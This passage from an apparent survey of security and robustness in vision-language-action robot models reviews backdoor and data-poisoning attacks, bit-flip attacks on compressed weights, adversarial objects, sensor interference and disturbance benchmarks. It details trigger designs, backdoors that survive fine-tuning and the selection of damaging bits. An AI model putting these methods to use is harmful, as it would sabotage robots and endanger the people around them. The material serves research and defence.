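The last row is Wang and colleagues' patch attack, which relies on finding a weakness in a finished model. It did much worse on the newer models, but most of the backdoors did not. A model that resists known patches may therefore be just as easy to backdoor as one that doesn't. All three models produce tokens, so the comparison can't be extended to flow-matching heads.

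Li, Zhao and colleagues warn that a failure rate also includes tasks the model would have failed anyway. This matters most for SpatialVLA on LIBERO-Long. With BackdoorVLA installed and no trigger present, the model completed only 14% to 23% of those tasks, depending on the kind of trigger it had learned. Even a 100% failure rate with the trigger present would therefore be weak evidence that the attack worked.

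BackdoorVLA's measure is stricter, because a robot is very unlikely to perform the attacker's sequence by accident. The trigger was a popcorn container in the scene plus the word "magic" in the instruction. Averaged over the models, the attack worked in 66.7% of attempts with the word alone, 46.2% with the container alone and 58.4% with both, so adding the container to the word made the attack less reliable. The gap between the word and the container was widest for OpenVLA on LIBERO-Goal, where the word alone worked every time and the container alone worked in 5.3% of attempts. That suite relies on the instruction to specify the task, which may be why the word was so much easier to learn there.

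More poisoned data didn't always make the attack stronger. For OpenVLA, raising the share from 2% to 4% lifted the attack's average success rate from 61.1% to 75.4%. Raising it to 10% added almost nothing to the average, although the rate on LIBERO-Long rose from 19.2% to 49.4%. In *ATAAT*, Chen, Long and colleagues (2026) report more than 80% targeted success with a visual backdoor and 5% poisoned data. Shares this small make data audits difficult, since 4% of a set of 50 demonstrations is two recordings.

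The attacks were weaker on a real Franka arm running π0-FAST. BackdoorVLA produced the attacker's sequence in 50% of triggered trials, and TabVLA's success rate fell to 20%. The model backdoored with BackdoorVLA completed only 60% of ordinary tasks. Li, Zhao and colleagues also tested a printed version of the chosen-action patch and counted 42.5% of trials as successful attacks. If the unpoisoned model was no better at ordinary tasks than the backdoored one, nearly all of those apparent successes could be normal task failures.

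None of the simple defences tested against BackdoorVLA on OpenVLA was good enough. Using a language model to screen instructions for suspicious words reduced attack success from 75.4% to 54.7%, and adding random noise to the images had no effect. Adding a protective sentence to the start of each instruction stopped the backdoor completely, but it also made the model fail every ordinary task.

### Whether fine-tuning removes a backdoor

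Evidence conflicts on whether a company can remove a backdoor from a downloaded checkpoint by fine-tuning it on the company's own clean data. *BadVLA* planted a backdoor in a model for one LIBERO suite, fine-tuned the model on another, and measured attack success of 71% to 100% on the new suite. The 71% comes from a model whose success rate without the trigger was only 70%. The attack-success formula implies that the trigger reduced task success to zero in every case, so fine-tuning had not weakened the backdoor.

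*Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) reports that BadVLA's attack success averaged only 31.7% on LIBERO after users fine-tuned the model on clean data. It also introduces INFUSE, which plants a backdoor only in parts of the base model that fine-tuning tends to leave unchanged. INFUSE's attack success after fine-tuning was 95.3% on LIBERO and 79.8% on real tasks. Its success rate on clean inputs was 95.0%, against 96.4% for a standard model. FlowHijack's attack success after fine-tuning falls between those of BadVLA and INFUSE. After 10,000 steps of clean fine-tuning, the locked-pose version had dropped from 100% to 67.7% on LIBERO-Goal and from 73.3% to 55.6% on LIBERO-Spatial, with most of the drop in the first 5,000 steps.

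The disagreement over BadVLA most likely arises because different fine-tuning recipes change different parts of the model, though nobody has tested this directly. A buyer can't assume that fine-tuning has removed a backdoor from a checkpoint, and an attacker who plans for fine-tuning can apparently build a backdoor that survives it.

### Triggers that combine several inputs

All of this suggests testing a model with unusual objects, words and poses. A trigger can also combine several inputs. Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026), in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, trained SmolVLA to misbehave only when a joint-state change, an image pattern and a particular word in the instruction appeared together. On a cube-sorting dataset, this worked on 71% of frames, and the model responded normally when a different word replaced the trigger word, even with the joint-state change and image pattern still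 present.

A tester who varies one input at a time would miss such a backdoor. With 20 poses, 20 objects and 20 phrases, testing each one separately takes 60 runs, but testing every combination takes 8,000. Even those 8,000 runs would miss a trigger that uses any other pose, object or phrase.

In a test of a two-part trigger on a second dataset, incomplete triggers set off the backdoor about as often as the complete one (46% against 43%). Repeating a triggered input exposed most of the successful backdoors because they responded the same way each time, but a tester would first have to come across the trigger. The scores come mainly from the first predicted action on 100 recorded frames. Syeda and Elmahallawy scripted the movements in their robot demonstration, so it isn't evidence that the backdoor would work on a real arm.

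Since no test set can contain every trigger, some researchers look for signs of a backdoor while the robot is working. *TMT* (2026) describes a detector that compares the model's internal features with those from runs trusted to be free of triggers. The operator does not need to know the trigger or have a clean copy of the model, but does need those trusted runs and has to accept some false alarms.

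### Flipping bits in a compressed model

The weights can change even after an honest developer has installed an honest model. Robots often run compressed weights to save memory. In the common INT8 format, each weight is an integer $q$ between −128 and 127 multiplied by a scale $s$ that many weights share:

$$\hat{W} = q\,s$$

The computer stores $q$ as eight bits. Suppose $q$ is 5 and $s$ is 0.001, so the weight is 0.005. If the top bit flips, $q$ becomes −123 and the weight becomes −0.123. A fault called Rowhammer can cause such flips. A program that reads certain rows of memory very rapidly can disturb cells in adjacent rows, including cells it has no permission to write to.

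Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* how few bits in a model's stored weights an attacker would have to flip to stop a robot from working. Their attacker knows the weights and has a few sample images. For each bit, the attacker estimates how much a flip would change the robot's action, based on how sensitive the action is to that weight and how much the flip would change the weight. For comparison, they flipped at least as many bits at random.

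| Model and suite | Action head | Clean success | After selected flips | After random flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | Tokens | 88.0% | 0% at 3 flips | 80.0% at 300 |
| OpenVLA, Object | Tokens | 80.0% | 0% at 5 | Not reported |
| OpenVLA, Goal | Tokens | 83.3% | 0% at 2 | Not reported |
| OpenVLA, Long | Tokens | 50.0% | 0% at 1 | Not reported |
| π0, Spatial | Flow matching | 70.0% | 0% at about 100 | About the same as clean at 300 |
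| π0, Object | Flow matching | 86.7% | 3.3% at 100 | 70.0% at 100 |
| π0.5, Spatial | Flow matching | 93.3% | 0% at 300 | 96.7% at 300 |

The first row is based on 50 attempts with no successes, so the true success rate is below about 7% with 95% confidence. The other rows are mostly based on 30 attempts. OpenVLA-OFT, which has a regression head, needed only one flip.

For OpenVLA on Spatial, the most damaging bits were in one early layer, with 3.1% of the weights, in the language model. The robot kept working after 300 random flips, about nine of which would be expected to land in that layer. The attack therefore depends on particular bits within the layer, so testing with random memory faults gives almost no information about the attack.

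Gao and colleagues attribute OpenVLA's collapse to small errors that build up over about 200 steps, but the errors weren't very small. On recorded frames, three flips moved its commands by an average of 0.105, or 62% of the typical command size. Three flips moved π0's commands by a similar proportion, 57%, but π0 needed about 30 flips to lose half its success. An open-loop test would have made the two models look similarly damaged.

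The damage can be selective. In another open-loop test, three bit flips reversed OpenVLA's gripper command on 99% of steps but left the arm's motion almost unchanged. The team also tried to use bit flips to plant a backdoor that would make the robot fail only when a checkerboard pattern was in view. The attempt failed because the robot's success rate fell to zero even without the pattern. This is weak evidence that such backdoors are impossible, and *FlipVLA* (2026) has since presented backdoor attacks that use only bit flips.

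### Why flow matching needed more flips

The gap between about 3 flips and about 100 is large, but its cause is unclear. One candidate is that denoising damps errors. Gao and colleagues changed π0's starting noise slightly and found that 16% to 38% of the change survived in the final action. They also derived a bound for a process that shrinks differences at a steady rate $\mu$. In such a process, denoising multiplies the largest possible effect of a weight change by

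$$C(\mu) = \frac{1 - e^{-\mu}}{\mu}$$

The measured shrinkage would correspond to a $\mu$ of about 1 to 1.8, or a $C(\mu)$ of roughly 0.46 to 0.64. That much damping would account for about a twofold difference in the number of flips, but the observed difference is about thirtyfold. This check is rough because the measurement doesn't establish that the rate is steady, and Tae and Lee also saw an early error in π0 grow again before denoising finished.

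π0 and OpenVLA differ in much more than their action heads. They have different backbones and training data, and π0 has a separate network for producing actions. No experiment has changed the head while keeping the rest the same.

The figure of 100 also depends on the search method. An earlier version of the attack, designed to enlarge the action in any direction, needed about 1,000 flips on π0. Gao and colleagues reduced this to about 100 by pushing every action in one fixed direction. A better search could lower the number again, so the result doesn't show that the model is safe against fewer than 100 flips.

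### From simulated faults to a real arm

In the physical experiment, a six-jointed arm running a version of π0.5 trained on real demonstrations had to put a block in a bowl. The arm succeeded in 14 of 20 trials with the intact model, 16 of 20 with 100 random flips, and 0 of 20 with 100 selected flips. The drop to zero is far too large to be chance, while the two extra successes with random flips are well within normal variation.

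Of the 100 weights the search selected, 99 were in the layer that outputs the action, and 96 of the flips changed the sign bit, which alters a weight the most. The random flips were spread over the whole model and all eight bit positions. A fairer control would have flipped the sign bits of random weights in the output layer. Without that control, the trial can't show how much of the damage came from careful selection and how much from flipping sign bits in that layer.

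In this trial, a collaborator wrote the altered values into the model without attacking the robot's memory, so the result shows what the flips would do if someone could cause them. GPUHammer, an earlier attack on graphics memory, produced eight flips on one type of card. That number is enough for OpenVLA but far below what π0 requires. An attacker would also need the right bits to sit in cells that can be disturbed, which varies from device to device. *FATCAT* (2026) has begun to test physical faults directly by aiming electromagnetic pulses at a small computer while it runs SmolVLA and controls an arm.

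### Protecting part of the weights

Because the damaging bits cluster, Gao and colleagues tested whether protecting a small part of the model would be enough. In an adaptive attack, they excluded the protected weights and searched the remaining ones again for the most damaging bit flips.

On a model with 90% clean success, protecting the sensitive early layer kept success at 80% after 3 bit flips, 83% after 10 and 60% after 100. The 60% comes from 18 successes in 30 attempts, so the true rate could be from about 41% to 77%. Protecting a random 3% of the weights instead left 10% success after 3 flips. The paper labels the model as having a direct head, but the scores match those of its token-based OpenVLA.

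In an open-loop test on OpenVLA-OFT, protecting only the action head did not increase the number of bit flips the attack needed, because the new search moved to the early layer and still needed only three. Protecting both the action head and the early layer, 5.3% of the weights, raised the number to 100. Extending protection to the first six layers, 20.6% of the weights, did not raise it further.

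The approach didn't carry over to π0, where protecting 14% of the action network failed because the search found enough damaging bits elsewhere. A flow-matching model like π0 would need protection over much more of its memory, up to a check on every weight. For a 7-billion-parameter INT8 model, one check byte for every eight bytes of weights would add about 0.9 gigabytes, and verifying the weights would take time while the robot is running.

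## Benchmarks of everyday disturbances

A robot can fail without being attacked, because a camera slips, a lens gets dirty or a command arrives late. Several benchmarks test for this by adding such faults to LIBERO's tasks. A high score on the original tasks can't replace these tests, because LIBERO's test scenes closely resemble the demonstrations that most models train on, so a model can do well by memorising which movements go with which scene.

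*LIBERO-PRO* and *LIBERO-Plus*, both from 2025, tested models under changed conditions. *LIBERO-PRO* varied the objects, their positions, the instructions, the tasks and the surroundings. *LIBERO-Plus* varied seven factors, including the camera's viewpoint, the lighting and the arm's starting pose. Models that scored high under the original conditions did much worse under the changed ones.

Two later results support the same point. *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (Sawada and Kasahara, 2026) measured 93.9% clean success for MINERVA, a policy with about half a million parameters that receives a task number instead of the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT, which is roughly 14,000 times larger, scored 96.7%. *VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) introduced new tasks that kept LIBERO's task structures, layout rules and style of instruction. Twelve models completed 32.9% of them on average. SimpleVLA-RL,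 which reportedly scores 99.1% on LIBERO, scored 8.0% on these tasks combined with a second set that differed more from the training data.

### Twenty-two disturbances in LIBERO-MOR

Chen and colleagues tested seven models with 22 disturbances at three strengths each. Every model attempted the same 40 tasks from the same five starting states, once without a disturbance and once in each of the 66 disturbed settings. That makes 13,400 attempts per model and 93,800 in total.

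Clean success ranged from 79% to 97%, and average success under disturbance ranged from 40% to 63%. The table shows retained success, the share of clean success that remains, for each part of the system that the disturbances affected.

| Model | Disturbed success | Retained overall | Images | Instruction | State readings | Commands | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 62.7% | 65% | 58% | 69% | 67% | 70% | 79% |
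| TBD-VLA | 59.5% | 62% | 64% | 56% | 52% | 66% | 79% |
| CogACT | 58.3% | 62% | 61% | 59% | 60% | 61% | 79% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 57.4% | 60% | 60% | 58% | 56% | 59% | 76% |
| AVA-VLA | 49.7% | 52% | 54% | 46% | 42% | 55% | 68% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 48.6% | 53% | 51% | 49% | 45% | 59% | 67% |
| UniVLA | 39.7% | 50% | 39% | 58% | 56% | 57% | 70% |

Ten of the 22 disturbances are image faults, so these count most toward the overall figure. Only two are scene changes, which did the least harm. One adds objects to the table, and the other changes the weight and friction of objects.

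These averages don't show some near-total failures. Adding one distracting clause to the instruction, with the original left intact, cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 92.5% to 0.5%, or one success in 200 attempts. AVA-VLA's fell from 95% to 1.5%. The other five models kept about 60% to 73% of their clean success. Averaged over the three strengths, OpenVLA-OFT retained 0.4% under distracting instructions but 64% to 67% under paraphrases, vague wording and typing errors.

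The meaning of the extra words is unlikely to be the cause, because Zhang and colleagues' contradictory instructions hardly affected OpenVLA-OFT. A longer instruction may instead look unlike anything in its fine-tuning data. A fault in the software that passes instructions to these two models would produce the same result, so someone should repeat the test with OpenVLA-OFT's original code.

UniVLA's task completion rate dropped from 79% to 4% under the mildest motion blur, which smears the image over five pixels. π0.5 completed 65% of tasks with that blur and 0.5% with a 15-pixel blur. TBD-VLA stayed between 64.5% and 66.5% at every blur level.

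All seven models did badly when something blocked part of the image. With 10%, 20% or 40% of the image covered, retained success averaged 32.7%, the lowest for any disturbance. Delaying commands by five control steps, a quarter of a second at LIBERO's usual rate, also hurt every model, leaving them with 16% to 45% of their clean success. Dropping up to a fifth of the commands did less harm than delay in every model, probably because a dropped command affects one movement while a delay affects all of them.

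### A large loss from harmless changes

Some of LIBERO-MOR's results are hard to believe. π0.5's success rate fell by 22.5 percentage points when the software compressed its camera images to JPEG quality 90, a change that most people wouldn't notice. It fell by 23 points when the light changed by 10%, but by 22.5 when the light changed by 75%. Under 21 of the 22 disturbances, its success rate was at most 76.5% at every strength.

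Chen and colleagues' limit of 220 steps per attempt might explain this plateau. Sawada and Kasahara allowed 220 steps for LIBERO-Spatial, 280 for Object and 300 for Goal, but 520 for LIBERO-Long. A quarter of the tasks come from LIBERO-Long, so if every attempt at those tasks ran out of time, the highest possible score would be 75%.

But the time limit alone can't explain the failures under disturbance if it applied equally to every run. π0.5 failed only six of its 200 clean attempts, so it must have completed at least 44 of the 50 on LIBERO-Long. Either the clean runs had more time than the disturbed ones, or even trivial disturbances slowed the arm enough to push it past the limit. Neither explanation accounts for π0.5 completing more tasks with five extra objects on the table (93%) than with one (75.5%). Comparing the clean and disturbed scores on LIBERO-Long alone would show how much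 the time limit matters.

Other teams found much smaller losses from mild faults. *StableVLA* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that π0.5's success rate fell from about 97% to 87% under image corruption at level 3 on a scale that runs to 5. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same public version of OpenVLA-OFT as Chen and colleagues and measured 93% success after turning the camera by five degrees. In LIBERO-MOR, success was 58.5% after a camera shift of up to five degrees and one centimetre.

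The two teams also ran the models differently. Chen and colleagues made every model execute ten commands before replanning, while Cui and colleagues kept the developers' settings for π0.5, which make it replan after five.

LIBERO-MOR's overall scores therefore probably exaggerate the harm from everyday faults. If the highest achievable success rate in the disturbed runs was 75%, π0.5 retained about 84% of the achievable performance, not 65%. The near-total failures are more reliable evidence of harm, because three of the four suites need at most slightly more than 220 steps, and a time limit can't explain a drop from 92.5% to 0.5%.

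### Changes to the robot's hardware

Cui and colleagues kept the tasks, objects and instructions the same and changed only the robot and its set-up. They tested nine models on 11 kinds of change, each at five strengths. They ran 500 attempts for each combination of suite, change and strength, for a total of 881,500.

Eight of the models ran all four suites. Their average success was 93.2% with the normal set-up, 91.4% at the lowest disturbance strength, 76.7% at the middle one and 50.9% at the highest. The many attempts cover only 40 tasks, and attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. The 95% interval for the middle strength is therefore 74.2% to 78.9%, about twelve times wider than if every attempt were independent.

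The table's first score column covers the eight models at the middle strength, and each of the last three columns gives one model's average score across all five strengths.

| Change | Middle strength | Eight models | OpenVLA-OFT | OFT-Plus | X-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 93.2% | 96.6% | 97.0% | 97.6% |
| Scene camera moved | 20° around the workspace, distance changed by a factor of 1.2 | 44.8% | 59.0% | 78.7% | 29.5% |
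| Scene camera turned | 10° | 59.6% | 70.1% | 86.7% | 32.9% |
| Robot base moved | 5 cm and 10° | 69.2% | 58.9% | 60.8% | 85.9% |
| Commands rotated | 10° | 75.2% | 67.3% | 66.3% | 96.8% |
| Different lens | Field of view changed by 8° | 77.7% | 87.4% | 92.2% | 65.8% |
| Control rate | 50 commands a second, not 20 | 78.6% | 66.1% | 65.3% | 55.7% |
| Table height | 4 cm | 84.6% | 80.3% | 78.5% | 55.5% |
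| Gripper pads | 15% larger or smaller | 84.6% | 87.2% | 87.4% | 87.0% |
| Wrist camera moved | 4° and 10 mm | 89.0% | 73.0% | 72.3% | 82.3% |
| Command strength | 20% too strong or too weak | 90.8% | 91.0% | 91.1% | 96.8% |
| Noise in reported hand pose | 10 mm and 2° | 93.1% | 96.4% | 96.8% | 92.7% |

Moving the scene camera hurt performance the most, even though the relevant objects usually stayed in view. Cui and colleagues checked every camera position and found a relevant object out of view in only 5% of the camera tests. At the fourth strength, OpenVLA-OFT completed 23% of LIBERO-Goal tasks after a camera move, although everything it needed was still in the image.

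OFT-Plus shows how narrow the benefit of robustness training can be. It has the same architecture as OpenVLA-OFT but was also trained on *LIBERO-Plus*'s disturbances. It did better when the scene camera moved, turned or had a different lens, which its training had covered. On everything else, including changes to the wrist camera, the two models were within two points of each other, so a test that moved only the scene camera would have made OFT-Plus look robust. Training on altered images didn't help with a rotated command frame, which mimics a miscalibration between camera and arm, because the rotation doesn't change the first image.

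In *On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model against Multi-Modal Perturbations* (ICLR 2026), Guo, Wu and colleagues studied 17 disturbances and also found that hardening a model against visual faults did not help with faults in other parts of the system. Training can transfer further between faults of a similar kind. In *STRONG-VLA*, Xie, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained models on a mixture of image and text faults and tested them on new faults of both types. OpenVLA-OFT gained 13.8 points on the new faults, almost as much as the 14.5 it gained on the familiar ones, but π0 gained only 5.6 points on the new faults, compared with 16.5 on the familiar ones.

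### Why absolute targets resist calibration errors

Rotating the commands barely affected X-VLA. At 25 degrees, the strongest setting, it still completed about 96% of tasks, while OpenVLA-OFT completed 14.5%. X-VLA outputs absolute hand poses, whereas the other models Cui and colleagues tested output delta commands.

In the earlier example, ten delta commands each move the hand 1 centimetre. If the controller rotates every command by 25 degrees, the hand ends up 4.3 centimetres from its target, unless the model sees the error in a later image and corrects it. With an absolute target, the arm can correct the error. If each step normally covers 17% of the remaining distance, a step rotated by 25 degrees still reduces that distance by about 15%, so the hand keeps getting closer to the target.

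This fits the results, but it isn't a controlled comparison, because X-VLA also differs from the other models in its training data and chunk length. X-VLA isn't robust in general, since it had some of the lowest scores after changes to the scene camera and ranked sixth of the eight models overall.

### Slow control loops and late commands

Slowing the control loop from 20 commands a second to 5 caused the lowest average score in LIBERO-RIG, 15.3%. In one movement that Cui and colleagues replayed, the arm covered about 17% of each requested distance in the usual 50 milliseconds and 64% in 200 milliseconds, so each command moved it much further than usual. OpenVLA-OFT also executes eight commands before using a new image, which took 1.6 seconds at the slower rate.

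Giving OpenVLA-OFT four times as long to finish raised its retained success only from 10% to 21%, while making it replan every 0.4 seconds raised it to 80%. This supports the earlier prediction, based on the architecture, that time spent moving based on an old image is itself a weakness, even when nothing else in the scene moves.

Cui and colleagues originally planned to include delayed commands as well. In a pilot, a delay of 400 milliseconds cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 97% to 1%. They left delay out of the final benchmark because other software can remove the problem by waiting for the arm to settle and then replanning. That works in LIBERO's static scenes, but a robot reacting to a moving person can't always wait.

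Decisions like this help explain why benchmarks disagree about which part of a VLA system is most fragile. Guo and colleagues found that the commands were most fragile. In LIBERO-MOR, command faults did less harm on average than faults in images, instructions or state readings, and in LIBERO-RIG, changes to camera position did the most harm at the middle strength. There is no common scale for comparing ten degrees of camera rotation with an error in the commands, so each ranking partly reflects how strong the researchers made each fault. Rankings of models also vary. π0 was the most robust model in the ICLR study but came fifth of eight in LIBERO-RIG, where π0.5 came first.

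### The conflict over proprioception

The two large benchmarks' results differ most for errors in the reported hand pose. With Cui and colleagues' strongest noise, 5 centimetres and 8 degrees, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell by only 1.9 points. With Chen and colleagues' strongest noise, 5 centimetres and 15 degrees, OpenVLA-OFT completed 11.5% of tasks. Across their seven models and three noise strengths, the success rate with this kind of noise was just 39% of the rate without it.

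The most likely explanation is that the noise entered at different places. Cui and colleagues corrupted only the reading the model received, while the controller that moves the arm still used the true position. In a second test, the controller used the corrupted values. The table shows OpenVLA-OFT's success on LIBERO-Spatial.

| Noise in hand position | Model receives the noise | Controller uses the noise |
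|---|---|---|
| 2 mm | 98.2% | 99.0% |
| 5 mm | 97.0% | 98.0% |
| 10 mm | 97.2% | 89.0% |
| 20 mm | 96.0% | 47.0% |

Chen and colleagues describe their noise as a change to the model's inputs, but their results look more like the right-hand column. When their software replaced every state reading with zeros, UniVLA completed 55% of tasks, slightly more than the 51.5% it completed at the mildest setting of the same fault. UniVLA evidently doesn't depend on those readings, yet noise in the hand pose cut its success to 11%. Chen and colleagues also list "State" as the entry point for the noise and "Sensor" as the entry point for missing readings. If the noise altered the simulated robot's state, the arm would have moved wrongly no matter how the model used its inputs.

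The results for missing readings are harder to explain. When Chen and colleagues replaced all the readings with zeros, success fell to 6.5% for OpenVLA-OFT and 0.5% for TBD-VLA but hardly changed for π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and CogACT. Cui and colleagues replaced OpenVLA-OFT's hand pose with random and frozen values, and the model still completed 97% of LIBERO-Spatial tasks. They did not try zeros, which may represent a pose far from anything in the training data. Their main noise tests also left the gripper reading intact, while Chen and colleagues may have replaced it with zeros too. Replacing the pose and the gripper reading with zeros separately, on the same version of the model, would show which one OpenVLA-OFT depends on.

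An unchanged score under noisy readings doesn't always show robustness, because some models don't use the readings. NORA and MolmoAct don't take them as input, so they scored exactly the same with and without the noise. X-VLA sets its absolute targets from the reported hand pose, and the strongest noise cut its success rate by 19.9 points.

An attacker who can alter only the pose reported to OpenVLA-OFT may achieve little with random errors, but one who can alter the controller's readings can send the arm off course directly. A faulty joint sensor would normally affect both the reported pose and the controller's readings, and Cui and colleagues acknowledge that their main test understates the effect of such a fault. A model that tolerates random noise may still have a backdoor triggered by the arm's starting pose.

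### Several disturbances at once

In a real workplace, the light may change on the same day that someone bumps the camera. Scores for single disturbances don't show what will happen then. If disturbances $a = 1, \dots, 6$ caused failures independently, the share of attempts that succeed under every one of them separately would be

$$S_{\text{indep}} = \prod_{a=1}^{6} S_a$$

where $S_a$ is the success rate under disturbance $a$ alone. For two disturbances with 75% success each, the product is 56%. But if both cause failures from the same starting states, 75% of the states survive both, and if they cause failures from different ones, only 50% do.

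Sawada and Kasahara used a benchmark called LIBERO-CTRL to compare the effects of single and combined disturbances. It has six disturbances: camera position, lighting, the arm's starting pose, image quality, errors in carrying out commands, and paraphrased instructions. They fixed 400 combinations of task, starting state and disturbance settings at each of three disturbance strengths. They ran each combination with each disturbance alone, then with all six together at the same settings.

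An *emergent failure* occurs when the robot succeeds under each disturbance alone but fails under all six together. A *compensated success* occurs when the robot fails under at least one disturbance alone but succeeds under all six together. The table gives both as shares of the 400 combinations.

| Model and strength | Emergent failures | Compensated successes | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, middle | 13.5% | 13.75% | +0.25 points |
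| UniVLA, mild | 16.5% | 12.5% | −4 points |
| VLA-JEPA, mild | 9.75% | 8.75% | −1 point |
| VLA-JEPA, middle | 22.75% | 11.75% | −11 points |
| π0.5, middle | 20.25% | 13.25% | −7 points |

For OpenVLA-OFT, the two kinds of change cancelled almost exactly, so combining the disturbances barely affected the average, even though it changed the outcome in more than a quarter of cases. VLA-JEPA failed 13% of attempts under six mild disturbances together, and three quarters of those failures were emergent, so testing each disturbance separately would not have revealed them.

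Chance could produce some of these changes. π0.5 and VLA-JEPA sample their actions randomly, so the same attempt can succeed once and fail the next time. A model that fails 5% of its runs at random, regardless of disturbances, would have a $0.95^6 \times 0.05$, or 3.7%, chance of succeeding six times and then failing. It would have about a 25% chance of failing at least once in six runs and then succeeding, so it would seem to have many compensated successes even though the disturbances don't interact.

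Sawada and Kasahara repeated the experiment for the models that sample randomly, and the rates changed by at most 2.75 points. A purely random process would also have stable rates, so a better control would be to repeat the identical disturbed run and count how often the outcome changes. The results for OpenVLA-OFT and UniVLA are stronger evidence, because those models don't sample randomly.

Xiao and colleagues found far greater damage from combined disturbances, largely because they searched for harmful combinations. They used two models to choose the settings and combinations that did the most damage without reducing both models' success to zero, then tested all 12 models. Average retained success was 16.5% with command errors and a changed starting pose, 8.5% with a combination of four disturbances and 2.9% with eight, for an overall average of 9.3%. X-VLA retained 52.4% under the first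 combination, the most of any model, and 3.5% under the second.

These figures describe bad cases rather than a typical working day. The baseline is also low, since the 12 models completed an average of only 22.3% of the undisturbed tasks. But the figures suggest that training on one disturbance at a time doesn't fully prepare a model for several at once. Fine-tuning π0.5 on the four-disturbance combination raised its score by 31.8 points in new scenes with the same combination, compared with 10.9 points for fine-tuning on *LIBERO-Plus*'s single disturbances.

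### What random disturbances say about attacks

A random test measures average success over a set of possible disturbances, and an attacker looks for the worst one. For any set $\Delta$ of permitted disturbances,

$$\min_{\delta \in \Delta} S(\delta) \;\le\; \frac{1}{|\Delta|}\sum_{\delta \in \Delta} S(\delta)$$

where $S(\delta)$ is the success rate under disturbance $\delta$. A low average proves that an attacker with access to the same disturbances can do at least that much damage. A high average gives no such assurance, because one harmful pattern among millions barely changes it.

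π0.5 shows how large the gap can be. It had the highest average score under disturbance in both LIBERO-MOR and LIBERO-RIG. Yet Tae and Lee's optimised patch ruined nearly all of its normally successful attempts, while a random patch ruined few. The bit-flip experiments on OpenVLA showed the same gap between random and chosen changes. Everyday robustness is worth having, but it can't be used to rank models by their resistance to attack.

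The everyday tests are more useful for finding attacks that need no skill. If the result for distracting instructions holds up outside LIBERO-MOR, anyone who can speak to a robot running OpenVLA-OFT could stop it working by adding a clause to its instruction, without knowing anything about its weights. Someone could also splash coffee on the camera lens, and simulated splashes cut the same model's success rate to between 26% and 52%.

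## Trials on physical robots

Almost all the results so far come from simulators. On a physical robot, a pattern or fault has to reach the model through a real camera, and the arm has to grip real objects. These differences can make an attack weaker or stronger.

### What changes outside the simulator

Reflections, awkward viewing angles and the robot's arm passing in front can all obscure a printed patch. The printer also changes the patch's colours, and the room's lighting and the camera's automatic exposure change them again.

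Small visual differences matter even without an attack. In *PolaRiS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a real arm while showing the model simulated images, and found that visual mismatch, including slight changes in lighting and missing shadows, caused most of the error in their simulated scores.

Real motors have slack and respond late, and real objects slip. *A Sim-to-Real Integration Pipeline for Training and Deployment* (2026) compared simulated arm paths with real ones and found deviations consistent with contact effects missing from the simulator, such as table friction. Simulators can also register false contact. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in RoboTwin, a popular simulator for two-armed robots, where a model placed a can correctly in a basket. The physics engine then wrongly detected an overlap and threw the can out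 at 22 metres a second, and the benchmark recorded a failure.

After each physical trial, an operator has to judge whether the robot succeeded and put the objects back, which never end up in exactly the same place. An operator who knows which trials include the attack may score and reset those trials differently. *AutoEval* (2025) automates both steps, which cut the human time needed by more than 99%.

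### A patterned ball on the table

In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed a "Universal Adversarial Object", a ball with a 3-centimetre radius and a surface pattern meant to disrupt many tasks. They optimised the pattern in RoboTwin against π0 and RDT, a diffusion model for two-armed robots. The attack is black-box, but the search required many model runs and took about a week.

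The paper's main result, a fall of 31.2–39.9 percentage points in average success, comes from simulation. The table averages the results of the 13 tasks directly, because the averages reported in the paper differ from these by up to 2.4 points.

| Simulated setting | Without the ball | With the ball | Fall | Retained success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDT, clean table | 59.5% | 27.2% | 32.3 points | 46% |
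| π0, clean table | 76.7% | 36.8% | 39.9 points | 48% |
| RDT, clutter and varied lighting | 33.2% | 2.0% | 31.2 points | 6% |
| π0, clutter and varied lighting | 35.7% | 1.8% | 33.8 points | 5% |

The ball ruined about half of the normally successful attempts on a clean table and about 95% in clutter, although the success rates fell by similar amounts. Yang and colleagues used ten random seeds per task. Ten attempts can't produce a success rate such as 83%, so each seed must cover several attempts, but the paper doesn't give the number.

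The physical trials used a 3D-printed ball and a two-armed Aloha robot on five of the tasks. Under attack, average success fell from 43.2% to 17.6% for RDT and from 60.2% to 28.4% for π0. The paper reports "transfer rates" of 81.4% and 82.2% and wrongly describes them as falls in success. They are the fall on the real robot divided by the fall in simulation. Because success without the attack was also lower on the real robot, the share of that success that remained under attack is a fairer comparison. That share was 41% for RDT and 47% for π0, against 46% and 49% for the same tasks in simulation, so the attack was at least as effective on the real robot.

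The transfer rate lies between 79% and 84% for all ten combinations of model and task. That agreement is hard to trust without the number of physical trials, which the paper also leaves out. Even with 100 trials per condition, chance alone should spread the rates over tens of percentage points.

Yang and colleagues report no test with a plain ball. The nearest substitute is simulated balls with patterns optimised for only one of the attack's goals. The weakest of these lowered success by 8 to 12 points, and a plain ball would probably do no more. So the pattern seems to explain most of the drop in success in simulation. Nobody has made the same comparison on the real robot, where a ball may also get in the arm's way.

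### Interference with cameras and microphones

An attacker can also target a robot's sensors directly. *Phantom Menace* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, AAAI 2026) studies six kinds of interference with cameras and two with microphones. The attacker needs equipment near the robot but no knowledge of the model. The camera attacks use lasers, projected light, electromagnetic interference and ultrasound, which can blur the picture by disrupting the camera's image stabiliser. The microphone attacks use inaudible signals to drown out an instruction or add a false one.

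To simulate added light, the team added a pattern to the ordinary image:

$$I_{\text{attacked}} = I_{\text{ordinary}} + I_{\text{malicious}}$$

For laser blinding and projected light, the researchers first recorded the pattern with real equipment. For electromagnetic faults, they imitated the stripes and the incorrectly joined frames that earlier research had documented. In the simulated microphone tests, the model received either the word "None" or its normal instruction followed by an order not to move.

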